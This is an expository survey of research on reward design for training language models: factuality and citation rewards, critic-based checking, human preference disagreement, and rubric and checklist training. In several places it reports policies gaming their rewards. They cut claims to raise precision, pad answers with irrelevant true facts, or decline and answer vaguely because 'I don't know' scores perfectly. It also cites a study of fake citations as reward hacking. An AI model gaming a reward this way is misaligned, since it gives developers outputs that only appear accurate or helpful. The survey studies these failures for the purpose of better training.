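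A policy can get a perfect score by making fewer claims. If it makes only its three highest-confidence claims and cites each one correctly, its precision is 3/3. Its recall is also 3/3, because recall counts only the claims in the answer, so combining the two measures doesn't penalize the omissions.

The score needs a measure of coverage that doesn't depend on which claims the policy makes. For example, the developer could list ten points that a good answer should include. If each claim in the example addresses one of them, and only points with a supported claim count, the longer answer covers 0.6 of the list and the short one 0.3. Averaging precision and coverage gives 0.675 for the longer answer and 0.65 for the short one. The longer answer would score lower than the short one if precision had slightly more weight.

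A model may omit citations even when a rule requires them. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a system for drafting scientific papers. Under such a rule, GPT-4o mini wrote confidently and without citations about all 60 subtopics that the researchers had included as traps. Citation precision would not reflect this, because it is calculated only from the citations a model gives. When the system restricted models to approved sources, they invented none of the 168 citations they gave.

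### Training on factuality

FActScore, also from 2023, measures accuracy without requiring citations. A language model splits a text into short claims, and another step checks each claim against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, so it measures precision and can reward short answers. VeriScore, a successor, searches the web and skips unverifiable statements.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned VeriScore into a training reward. The original took about two minutes to check an answer, and they reduced this to under five seconds. If an answer makes T claims and F of them have support, its reward is

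F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μw

where w is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The middle term rewards detail, and the weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms count. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different weights and averaged the results over six benchmarks.

| Reward | Supported claims, share | Supported claims per answer | Judge prefers it to the original |
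|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding only precision did not shorten these answers. One reason may be the 1 in the denominator, which prevents division by zero but also favours longer answers. Three correct claims earn 0.75, while thirty earn 0.97. The policy learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed facts about immigration law. The judge favoured relevant answers, which corrected this but slightly lowered precision. No people checked the results, because the researchers considered human fact-checking too expensive.

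Answers got shorter in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave a reward of 1 only if a judge found every sentence supported. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, while the average number of claims fell from 16.0 to 11.7. Coverage of a list of key points for each question fell from 0.46 to 0.33. The trained model also got worse at creative writing, which the test for support didn't cover.

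Rewarding only coverage had the opposite effect, lengthening answers to 36 claims on average and cutting the share with full support to 10%. The best compromise gave 50% of the weight to support, 40% to coverage and 10% to a judge's preference. It raised support to 27% and coverage to 0.50, avoiding the loss of content but giving up most of the gain in accuracy.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result from another all-or-nothing reward. A judge compares the answer with web pages and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds one. After training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model made 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the lost claims were errors. Training with a version of the VeriScore reward made the text vaguer and cut the model's score on a general chat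 benchmark from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward left it at 53.9.

Under this reward, "I don't know" always scores 1 because it contradicts nothing. No guess can score higher, so only the penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the policy answering. When that penalty was too weak, the policy wrote short, uninformative answers. With a suitable penalty, the 8-billion-parameter model declined 55% of the questions in one set, mostly ones it would have got wrong. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the balance between answering and declining short questions directly in the reward, with 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Guessing then scores higher on average than declining whenever the chance of being right is above 10%.

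Judging an answer's overall quality is a poor substitute for checking its facts. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used a judge's overall rating as the reward instead, the share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Training on people's preferences may have the same problem if people favour answers that only look well supported. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out a test of this idea that compares how often versions of the same model invent citations before and after each stage of post-training.

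### Checking only the most doubtful claim

An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 claims, and checking all of them for every answer in a training run takes a lot of computation. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of checks by training a second model, the critic, to pick out a claim in each biography that is likely to be false. After a test confirms that the claim appears in the biography, FActScore's checker compares it with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer, the model that produced the biography, gets 0. The rewards are reversed if the claim is true.

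A perfect critic would need to pick only one claim to check, because a text is free of errors exactly when its most doubtful claim is true. Real critics miss errors, and finding them gets harder as the writer improves. In biographies by the original 8-billion-parameter model, about 35% of the claims were false, so even a claim picked at random would often have been false. After training, only 11% were false. The critic in the experiments proposed four claims to check per biography.

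Wu and colleagues tested a model trained with RLAC on biographies of 50 people who were not in the training set. Of its claims, 88.9% were correct, compared with 86.7% for a model trained with a method that checked every claim. RLAC needed about 77,000 checks and the other method about 439,000. The RLAC biographies averaged fewer errors (3.0 instead of 3.8) but also slightly fewer correct claims (24.3 instead of 25.1). FActScore supplied both the training signal and the final measurement, so the comparison doesn't show whether either model learned to exploit FActScore's mistakes.

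The critic has to keep learning. With a smaller writer, precision reached 82.5% when the critic was frozen and 81.7% when it kept training. But the number of correct claims fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8 with the frozen critic, and rose to 21.6 with the critic that kept training. Every biography had to be eight sentences long, so the writer trained with the frozen critic must have put less into each sentence.

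### Rewarding agents for their evidence

Research agents can earn rewards for their citations as well as their conclusions. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses questions with known answers. An agent earns most of its reward for finding the answer. It earns the rest for citing evidence for the steps that lead there, but only if its final answer is right. This prevents an agent from earning credit for a well-documented wrong answer, but it also gives no credit for careful work that fails at the last step.

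A separate reward for citations may add little once the main score is good. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research agent trained on both rubric scores and a citation reward. After 650 steps, halfway through training, the researchers split the run in two and switched off the citation reward in one branch. That branch finished with an average benchmark score of 61.2, and the other with 60.6. Both branches had already trained with the citation reward, so the result doesn't show that the agent could have done without it from the start.

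### Sources that are wrong or missing

A source can exist, match its citation and support the claim, and still be wrong. DeepMind found that GopherCite, when asked about common misconceptions, could quote real pages in support of false answers. Scientific papers have the same problem. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that the Retraction Watch database lists more than 55,000 retractions, over 10,000 of them from 2023. A lookup can catch a paper that a journal has already retracted, but only an expert is likely to notice an unreliable one before then.

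An expert may also object to which sound sources a paper cites. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with some invented references, the genuine ones were skewed more toward already prominent authors than the references in comparable papers were. A list of valid citations can give a distorted picture of the field.

Some claims have no source to check them against, such as a new experimental result or what someone said in an unrecorded meeting. A scorer that requires support gives these claims no credit even when they are true, while one that only looks for contradictions accepts them even when they are false. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a reward of the second kind. They reduced the problem by dropping training questions for which they found fewer than three web pages, so the model had little practice on the subjects where fabrication is hardest to detect.

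## Studies of human judgement and how much of it can be written down

The people whose verdicts serve as the standard in an audit often disagree. Two reviewers put citations into the same category 81% of the time, and two experts gave an olympiad solution the same grade 58% of the time. An outsider could settle most of those disagreements by looking up the reference or finding the gap in the proof. When people disagree about which of two stories is better, there is no reference or proof to check, so a developer can learn only from their choices. How useful those choices are depends on why people differ and how much of their judgement a program or a written criterion can reproduce.

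### What a rate of agreement means

In 2022, the contractors who compared outputs for InstructGPT, OpenAI's preference-trained version of GPT-3, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Very different situations could produce that rate. If every comparison splits people 84 to 16, two people picked at random choose alike with a probability of 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%. The rate is about the same if everyone agrees on 45% of the comparisons and people choose at random on the other 55%. A reward model can learn a clear favourite from every comparison in the first situation, but from only 45% of them in the second.

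Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a newer and larger measurement in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, using reviews of 32,765 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided each paper's reviews into two random halves. The rank correlation between the halves' average recommendations was 0.54, where 1 means both halves put the papers in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Half of the reviews were still enough to rank an accepted paper above a rejected one 88% of the time, partly because the people who make the decisions read the reviews first.

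Written rules don't guarantee agreement. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. They also cite studies in which mathematicians agreed, without written rules, about which proofs are beautiful but disagreed when they had to rate each proof on an absolute scale. This is a reason to judge elegance by collecting comparisons rather than scores.

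### Error, taste and circumstance

Suppose 60% of raters choose a brief answer to a question and 40% choose a detailed one. Perhaps everybody prefers the brief answer but many raters click carelessly, or perhaps 40% prefer the detailed one. The recorded choices are the same in both cases, so the reward model is too. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it scores the brief answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

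Training can turn this narrow lead into a policy that always answers briefly. If a group of four attempts contains two brief answers and two detailed ones, GRPO gives the brief answers an advantage of +1 and the detailed ones −1. It would give the same advantages if 99% of people preferred brevity, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model limits how far the policy moves toward brevity. Always answering briefly serves everyone if the 40% who chose detailed answers were careless, but if they meant their choices, it always gives two in five users the answer they like less.

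Mixing the two styles in proportion to their popularity works less well than always using the more popular one. A policy that answered briefly 60% of the time would match the user's taste in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of cases, compared with 60% for one that is always brief. Doing better than 60% requires information about what the particular user wants.

Researchers can separate error from taste if the same person makes several judgements. A careless rater's choices change from one occasion to the next, while a rater who likes detail keeps choosing it. Researchers can't make this distinction from a single round of review, like the one in which METR's maintainers accepted 68% of previously merged changes.

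Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked for stable differences between people in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. PRISM contains ratings from 1,396 people in 35 countries, who had a median of six conversations each with language models. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of a conversation, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers.

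People differed in how much they rewarded length. With other measured features equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on average, and the standard deviation of this effect across people was 0.17. If the effect follows a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter answer.

The effect of most features varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. Some of this variation was systematic. For example, longer answers had a larger advantage when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial. A rater who seems inconsistent may therefore be responding sensibly to different requests.

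Six conversations were too few to learn any one person's taste. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated the person's weights separately from each half, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated. Simulations showed that this would happen even if the stable differences were real. However, a second statistical method with fewer assumptions did not confirm the difference for length.

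A model of average tastes put pairs of answers in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of average tastes raised it by 1.11. Chen and colleagues also cite a follow-up that re-recruited 530 of the participants two years later and found only marginal gains from training a model on one person's choices instead of everyone's. A developer who wants to serve both sides when users split 60 to 40 probably has to collect a much longer history of each user's choices or ask users what they prefer.

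### What people say they want

Asking people what they value also has problems. Before their conversations, the PRISM participants rated how important seven qualities were to them. On average, they rated being helpful and relevant at 90 out of 100, being factual and informative at 89, being safe at 81, and reflecting their own values at 54. The survey didn't ask about length, formatting or refusals.

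Those omitted features predicted ratings at least as well as simple text measures of the seven qualities did. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.9 points per standard deviation, and refusal and disclaimer language subtracted 2.1. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference, despite the importance participants had given to safety.

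The effect of length may come partly from content, since participants also perceived longer answers as more informative. The median answer had only 57 words, so a longer one was usually a fuller paragraph. People may not reward extra length in the much longer answers that newer models can write.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people rewarded the qualities they had said they valued, and the result depended on how the team measured those qualities. They first used counts from the text, such as vocabulary variety for creativity and the density of numbers and names for factuality. People who said they valued a quality gave these counts no detectable extra weight.

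The researchers then used other participants' opinions of the model behind each answer. When a person valued a quality one standard deviation more, a model's reputation for that quality counted for 0.9 points more in that person's ratings. The effect disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the reputation for a different quality. People who valued creativity favoured models that others found creative, although the vocabulary measure had not detected this. The effect is small compared with that of length, and it applies to whole models, not individual answers.

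Participants' specific requests were more informative about length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their ranking of the seven qualities added no detectable information about how much weight they gave length.

A developer who asks people for criteria will get words like "creative", which a judge has to interpret, and may never hear about length, which a program can measure exactly. Someone may still be able to write down a criterion that people don't mention. But it isn't obvious that a rubric should include everything people reward. Someone may give a longer answer a higher mark but, on reflection, want answers to be short. Ratings alone don't show which of these preferences a model should satisfy.

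### Three ways to predict a choice

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure the share of human judgement that programs and written criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts from coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour, with 317 million judgements that people had made during ordinary work or leisure. About 16 million of these are individually recorded decisions, and most of the rest are totals such as vote counts. The collection, CreativePreferences, has 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting which stories readers upvoted or which papers a conference accepted.

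The researchers compared three predictors, which correspond roughly to a checker, a judge with a rubric, and a reward model:

- **Programs only.** Programs measure features of the text, and a small trained model combines the results.
- **Programs and criteria.** A language model also judges how well the text meets each of many written criteria, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning".
- **Full model.** An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns from the texts themselves and the recorded outcomes. One version also sees the scores from the programs and criteria, and the better version counts.

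Some of the criteria in the study came from a library of 53,413 criteria that people had already published in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. Language models generated the others from examples of favoured and unfavoured texts.

The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen favoured text a higher score than a randomly chosen unfavoured one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The study defines two gaps:

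verifiability gap = AUC(programs and criteria) − AUC(programs)

articulability gap = AUC(full model) − AUC(programs and criteria)

For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people write stories to a given prompt, the three scores were 0.609, 0.665 and 0.792. The verifiability gap is therefore 0.056 and the articulability gap 0.127. The share of predictable preference that programs and criteria capture is

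(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%

The table gives the same calculation for eight of the 28 tasks with a usable full model.

| What the predictor had to predict | Who decided | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Articulable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for a story | readers | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of a research paper | other researchers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
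| Spotlight or talk for an accepted paper | conference chairs | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
| Upvotes for a joke | readers | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Accepted answer to a programming question | the asker | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Agency's response to a public comment | the agency | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| News coverage of a press release | editors | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.774 | 91% |
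| Accepted answer to a mathematics question | the asker | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |

The last column covers only the part of preference that the full model could predict. For accepted mathematics answers the figure is 92%, but the full model is right only 64% of the time. The preferences it fails to predict may reflect personal taste, chance, or shared judgement that the model didn't learn.

The study also uses "verifiable" in a weak sense. Of its 940 program features, 918 are surface statistics such as length, paragraphing and vocabulary. Only 17 run anything, and all of those are software tests. One program meant to check a story's plot counts words and paragraphs and tests whether words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" become more common after the opening. A policy trained against it could raise its score by adding paragraph breaks. The score for programs therefore mostly shows how well structural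 properties predict preference, and gives little evidence of what a checker could certify.

"Articulable" is broad in a different way, because it covers criteria that use words like "elegant". One of the mathematics criteria is the elegance and beauty of the proof, briefly explained in terms of brevity and inevitability. A judge can apply this criterion because it has already learned from many texts what people call elegant. Sibley denied that anyone could replace such a word with conditions that a person without taste could check. A high articulable share is compatible with this claim, because the criteria don't have to replace the word.

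### How large the gap really is

Part of the full model's lead may come from cues that have little to do with quality. Spangher and colleagues listed 70 such cues for the stories, including the density of blank lines and the amount of dialogue punctuation. Statistically controlling for these cues lowered the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737. If the score for programs and criteria stays at 0.665, their share of the full model's gain over chance (an AUC of 0.5) rises to 0.165/0.237, or about 70%.

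This correction puts the full model at a disadvantage. If good stories tend to contain more dialogue, removing the influence of dialogue also removes some real differences in quality. The comparison also leaves the score for programs and criteria uncorrected. Still, the full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three of the 13 tasks that had this correction. Its lead was clear for stories and citations but tiny for public comments. The researchers regard the other ten results as uninformative because the method removes too much, but those results don't support a gap either.

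Criteria the researchers missed could also explain some of the gap. For the stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve seemed to level off at 0.668. But adding criteria found by three other published methods raised the AUC to 0.703, so the apparent ceiling was partly a limit of one search procedure.

After allowing for criteria that nobody has found yet, the researchers put the upper limit at 0.712, which would mean that 73% of the predictable preference can be put into words. Across 13 tasks, the same adjustments cut the average unarticulated share from 38% to 21%. For the stories, dividing the highest estimate for the criteria by the corrected estimate for the full model gives 0.212/0.237, or 89%. This combines the most favourable figure for the criteria with the least favourable one for the full model, so the true share is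 probably between 57% and 89%. No expert wrote criteria for the study, so a rubric by an experienced editor might do better still.

Other explanations accounted for less of the gap. Better prompts for the judge added at most 0.05 to the AUC, and a better judge added at most about 0.03. More flexible ways of combining the criteria made no difference. In five tasks with enough newer texts, the gap was about the same for texts written after the Llama model's training data ended, which suggests that the gap didn't arise because the model had seen popular texts in pretraining. Fitting separate criteria to different genres or communities didn't close the gap either.

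To see what the criteria were missing, two people read 50 texts per task that the full model rated highly and the criteria did not. They most often noticed clear writing, a twist or a wider point at the end, and novelty. Adding these qualities to the criteria narrowed the gap by no more than 0.025. Part of the gap may come from information the judge didn't have. A judge that reads one story at a time can't assess novelty well, because it can't tell whether many other stories open the same way. The full model had read those other stories during training, and giving the judge access to them might close some of the gap.

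### Jokes, prizes and votes

Written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference for jokes on the forum r/Jokes, although the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. One of the two strongest criteria was misdirection, meaning that the joke sets up one reading and then reveals another. The other was how likely people are to share the joke, which is close to asking whether they will upvote it, since people tend to share the jokes they upvote. A judge that knows which jokes spread can apply this criterion without being able to explain why they are funny.

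Programs did worst on the humour tasks, where overall they captured only about a third of what programs and criteria captured together. A developer could therefore plausibly train a model on jokes with a rubric, but not with a checker.

None of the predictors distinguished the sketches that the television show *Saturday Night Live* broadcast from those it cut after the dress rehearsal. The test used only 72 scripts, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the decision plausibly depended on performance and timing, which aren't on the page.

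Across the 28 tasks, expert picks, such as prizes and editors' lists, were the most articulable, and community votes were the least. Gatekeepers' decisions, such as accepting a paper or removing a post, fell in between. The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision. Spangher and colleagues connect this to the idea that groups share tacit knowledge, and suggest that people who have to defend a selection favour reasons they can state.

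Votes also depend on circumstances outside the text. On Mathematics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the earlier of two answers to the same question got the higher score 67% of the time, while the longer one did so only 53% of the time. The researchers corrected for timing in the mathematics data, but similar effects elsewhere could make votes seem harder to explain than they are.

The three kinds of judgement can be compared more closely in academia, because papers from the same conference receive all three. The articulable share was 64% for spotlights and talks, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. These differences are small, and the figure for spotlights and talks is especially uncertain because the search for criteria was incomplete. Expert picks were also the hardest to predict by any method, so a rubric may capture most of what is predictable about a jury's choice and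 still often fail to predict the winner.

### Whether correct answers win

Spangher and colleagues report that correctness checks barely predict which mathematics answers askers accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. It would be easy to conclude that people care more about style than truth. But a perfect checker would get a similar score if nearly all the answers were correct. If a share a of the accepted answers and a share b of the others are correct, its AUC is

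AUC = 0.5 + (a − b) / 2

With 98% of accepted answers and 88% of the others correct, choosing between an accepted answer and another by correctness alone, and guessing when both are correct or both are wrong, would pick the accepted one with probability 0.55. Even if askers cared only about correctness, they would have to choose between two correct answers on other grounds.

The study doesn't measure how many of the site's answers are correct, so this explanation remains unconfirmed, but its software data show how the effect works. Only 1.8% of the proposed code changes broke a test that had passed before, so a perfect detector of such changes could reach an AUC of at most 0.558, even if maintainers rejected every one. In the study's collection of competition programs, 90% to 94% had already passed the contest's tests, which left little for a correctness check to predict.

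The mathematics checks may also be poor. Language models wrote them as short programs that read the text of an answer. One is called "machine-checkable-proof check", but nobody translated the answers into Lean and ran a proof checker. A weak check gives a score near 0.5 whether or not correctness matters to the reader.

Another mathematics task had a real answer key. The researchers took solutions from the forum Art of Problem Solving and predicted whether each used the same approach as a reference solution. About 76% of the final answers that a program could extract were right, and correctness alone predicted a matching approach with an AUC of 0.649. When the researchers kept only solutions with right answers, the AUC of a predictor based on the solution's words fell from 0.726 to 0.594. Much of its success had come from distinguishing complete, correct solutions from fragments and wrong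 ones. The task concerns choice of method rather than readers' preferences, but it shows that correctness can predict a judgement when enough of the texts are wrong.

The same limit applies to a policy in training. Once nearly every attempt is correct, a correctness checker provides little further training signal, even if some of the explanations are much clearer than others. Further improvement requires a scorer that can tell those explanations apart. For the accepted answers, criteria such as whether every inference is justified and whether the argument is brief and clear raised the AUC from 0.591 to 0.632, so a rubric can supply some of the missing signal.

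### Stories without mistakes

A reward model may score better writing higher only because it contains fewer errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed group and the research community M-A-P, tests this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which include fiction, poetry and advertising copy. A filter first removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

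Trained annotators then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different. The first condition removes few pairs, because two of three annotators must favour the same text whenever none scores the two equally. The required score difference is a stricter filter.

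Four standard reward models, which give each text a numerical score, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Fourteen language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better, and the best reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. *Beyond Correctness* contrasts the 52.7% with the 95% that reward models reach on an older benchmark's objective tasks, and suggests that preference training mainly teaches models to detect errors.

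The evidence for this is suggestive but uneven. The two benchmarks contain different texts, so we can't attribute the whole drop from 95% to 52.7% to the missing errors. A cleaner test would score the same pairs with and without mistakes. One of the four reward models, AceMath, was built for mathematics. Its English results are almost identical to Skywork-Gemma's in every genre, which suggests a copying error. A third model, RM-Mistral, reached 62.6% in English, which is well above chance on 1,200 pairs.

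Some of the most dramatic figures are based on very few texts. AceMath's accuracy on Chinese poetry was 18.2%, but nearly all the models' scores in that category are multiples of one eleventh. The category therefore probably contains only 11 pairs, and AceMath would have picked the preferred poem in two of them.

Length may still have been another clue to which text was preferred. In English, the lengths of the preferred texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so a rule that picks the text of more unusual length might beat guessing.

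The explanation that reward models need to reason first is also doubtful. The three reasoning models averaged about 65%, and one of them scored 50.3% in Chinese. Spangher and colleagues' full model writes out no reasoning, yet it ranked the more popular of two stories higher 79% of the time, or 74% after the correction for other cues.

The training data probably explain more of the difference. Spangher and colleagues trained their model on votes from the same forum whose stories it then ranked. *Beyond Correctness* tested existing reward models on judgements by annotators whose choices were not in the models' training data. The forum's writers also varied widely in ability, and nobody removed the stories with mistakes, so the differences between stories were probably easier to detect. The two results suggest that a reward model can learn a particular audience's taste in stories, but general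 preference training transfers poorly to fine differences between competent texts. Training one of the four reward models on some of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs and testing it on the rest would show how much the training data matter.

### From ranking texts to training a writer

All these studies score existing texts. Spangher and colleagues come closest to how a reward model is used, because they test which of several texts each predictor would pick. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model's first choice matched people's more often than that of the predictor using only the criteria. When the two picked different papers in the citation task, the full model's pick was the highly cited one about four times as often as the other predictor's. For stories, the ratio was only about 1.5 to 1.

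The researchers also had three language models write new stories. For a prompt about a necromancer, the story ranked highest by the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, about half of it dialogue, with strong escalation and payoff. The story ranked highest by the full model was a first-person account with no dialogue and a distinctive voice. Each predictor ranked the other's top story around tenth out of 22.

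Over many prompts, the stories that the full model ranked highest scored at about the 70th percentile on the written criteria, while those that ranked highest on the criteria scored at only about the 60th percentile under the full model. The researchers infer that selecting by written criteria loses some of what readers prefer but the criteria leave out. But nobody asked readers which of the new stories they liked, so the comparison shows that the two predictors disagree, not which one is right.

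Training a policy against a predictor would test the predictor much harder than choosing among 22 stories does, because the policy's stories could drift away from the ones the full model learned from. Written criteria could fail too, since a policy can learn to put escalation and payoff into every story until readers tire of them. Spangher and colleagues leave such a training run to future work, but researchers at Meta have trained a writing model against a judge whose rubric came from comparing expert prose with a model's.

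## Training experiments that replace preference with criteria or comparisons

To train a writing model against a rubric, as Meta did, developers have to turn a judge's rulings on several criteria into one number. Most use a weighted average. If the judge gives criterion k a score sₖ between 0 and 1, and the criterion has weight wₖ, the reward is

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

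The one-page answer with the sum, the proof and the citations could be entirely correct but have clumsy prose and an explanation that is hard to follow in places.

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The proof holds | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The citations support their claims | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The explanation is clear | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The prose is pleasant | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

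The weighted scores add up to 8 and the weights to 10, so the page earns 0.8.

The choice of criteria also affects how much each property counts, sometimes by accident. If the rubric listed "easy to follow" as well as "clear", with a weight of 2 each, clarity would account for 4/12 of the reward instead of 2/10. A property missing from the rubric earns no reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes criteria that a judge grades on a scale from atomic criteria, which get a yes or a no. Atomic criteria look more like the rules a program checks, but a judge still has to follow the argument to decide whether a proof holds.

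### Checklists

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested atomic criteria on 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. Small models first wrote answers of varying quality to each instruction. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions covering the ways an answer could fail, and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100. For an instruction to write a sentence with the word "dense", the questions were whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75).

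The large model also acted as judge, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 on every question. It wrote a checking program only when it was highly confident that a program could decide the question exactly. Where a program existed, the researchers averaged its verdict with the judge's score. An answer that lacks the required word "dense" therefore scores 45 on that item if the judge mistakenly gives it 90. The programs also made mistakes. For an instruction to translate a greeting into Spanish, the program gave full marks to a garbled mixture of languages that the judge scored 0.

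The researchers sampled two answers to each instruction from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more probable relative to the other, without using a separate reward model during training. The baselines used the same method but chose the better answer with one of two existing reward models, Skywork or ArmoRM, or with the same judge and no checklist.

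| What chose the better answer | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge and programs with a checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

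The first three benchmarks test whether answers obey stated constraints, and the checklist-trained model did best on all of them. On IFEval, which a program scores, its strict score only held steady while the baselines' scores fell. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's, with corrections for style or length. Training with the Skywork reward model gave the best results on both, so the paper's title is too broad.

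Training with the checklist beat training with the same judge without one on all five benchmarks, which suggests that writing the criteria down helped. How the criteria were produced also mattered. When the large model wrote checklists from the instruction without seeing any answers, the FollowBench score rose only to 72.8. The researchers also had to add a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, because early versions of the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

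Checklist scores predicted people's preferences less accurately than the reward models did. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, they identified the preferred answer 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the Skywork reward model. A scorer that agrees less with people's overall choices can therefore still work better for training a particular property.

In *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained to write reads the judge's rubric before it starts. To make the rubric, a model proposes 15 to 20 criteria for each writing request, merges them into 5 to 8, and describes what an answer must show to earn each score. On WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 writing requests, this method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 0.681 to 0.863. The score was 0.097 lower when a model wrote the rubrics without these separate steps. At test time, a small model supplies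 a rubric for each new request, so part of the gain may come from more detailed instructions rather than better writing skills.

### Rewards from stored answers

Other researchers still use a program as the scorer but change what it checks. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) starts from about 20,000 prompts in existing preference datasets, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The policy sees the prompt and both answers in random order, reasons about them, and writes A or B in a box. A program compares the letter with the recorded choice.

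This trains the policy to judge answers rather than write them. The policy's responses stayed very short when the researchers used only these questions, so they added some ordinary preference training, with a weight of 0.1, using a reward model's scores on a small set of other prompts.

They compared this mixture with training on a reward model alone, using the same number of samples and computing budget. For a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the average over seven benchmarks was 32.66 before training, 37.47 with the reward model and 40.76 with the multiple-choice questions. DPO on the same pairs reached only 33.77, so the extra preference data doesn't explain the gain. For a model of similar size that doesn't reason before answering, the advantage over the reward model shrank to half a point.

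The average combines benchmarks with very different scales. About three quarters of the 3.29-point advantage comes from AlpacaEval and a creative-writing benchmark, both scored by language models. The checker in training is exact, but it verifies only that the policy picked the recorded answer, which is still a preference. Where tastes differ, even a policy that always picks the majority's choice will sometimes be marked wrong.

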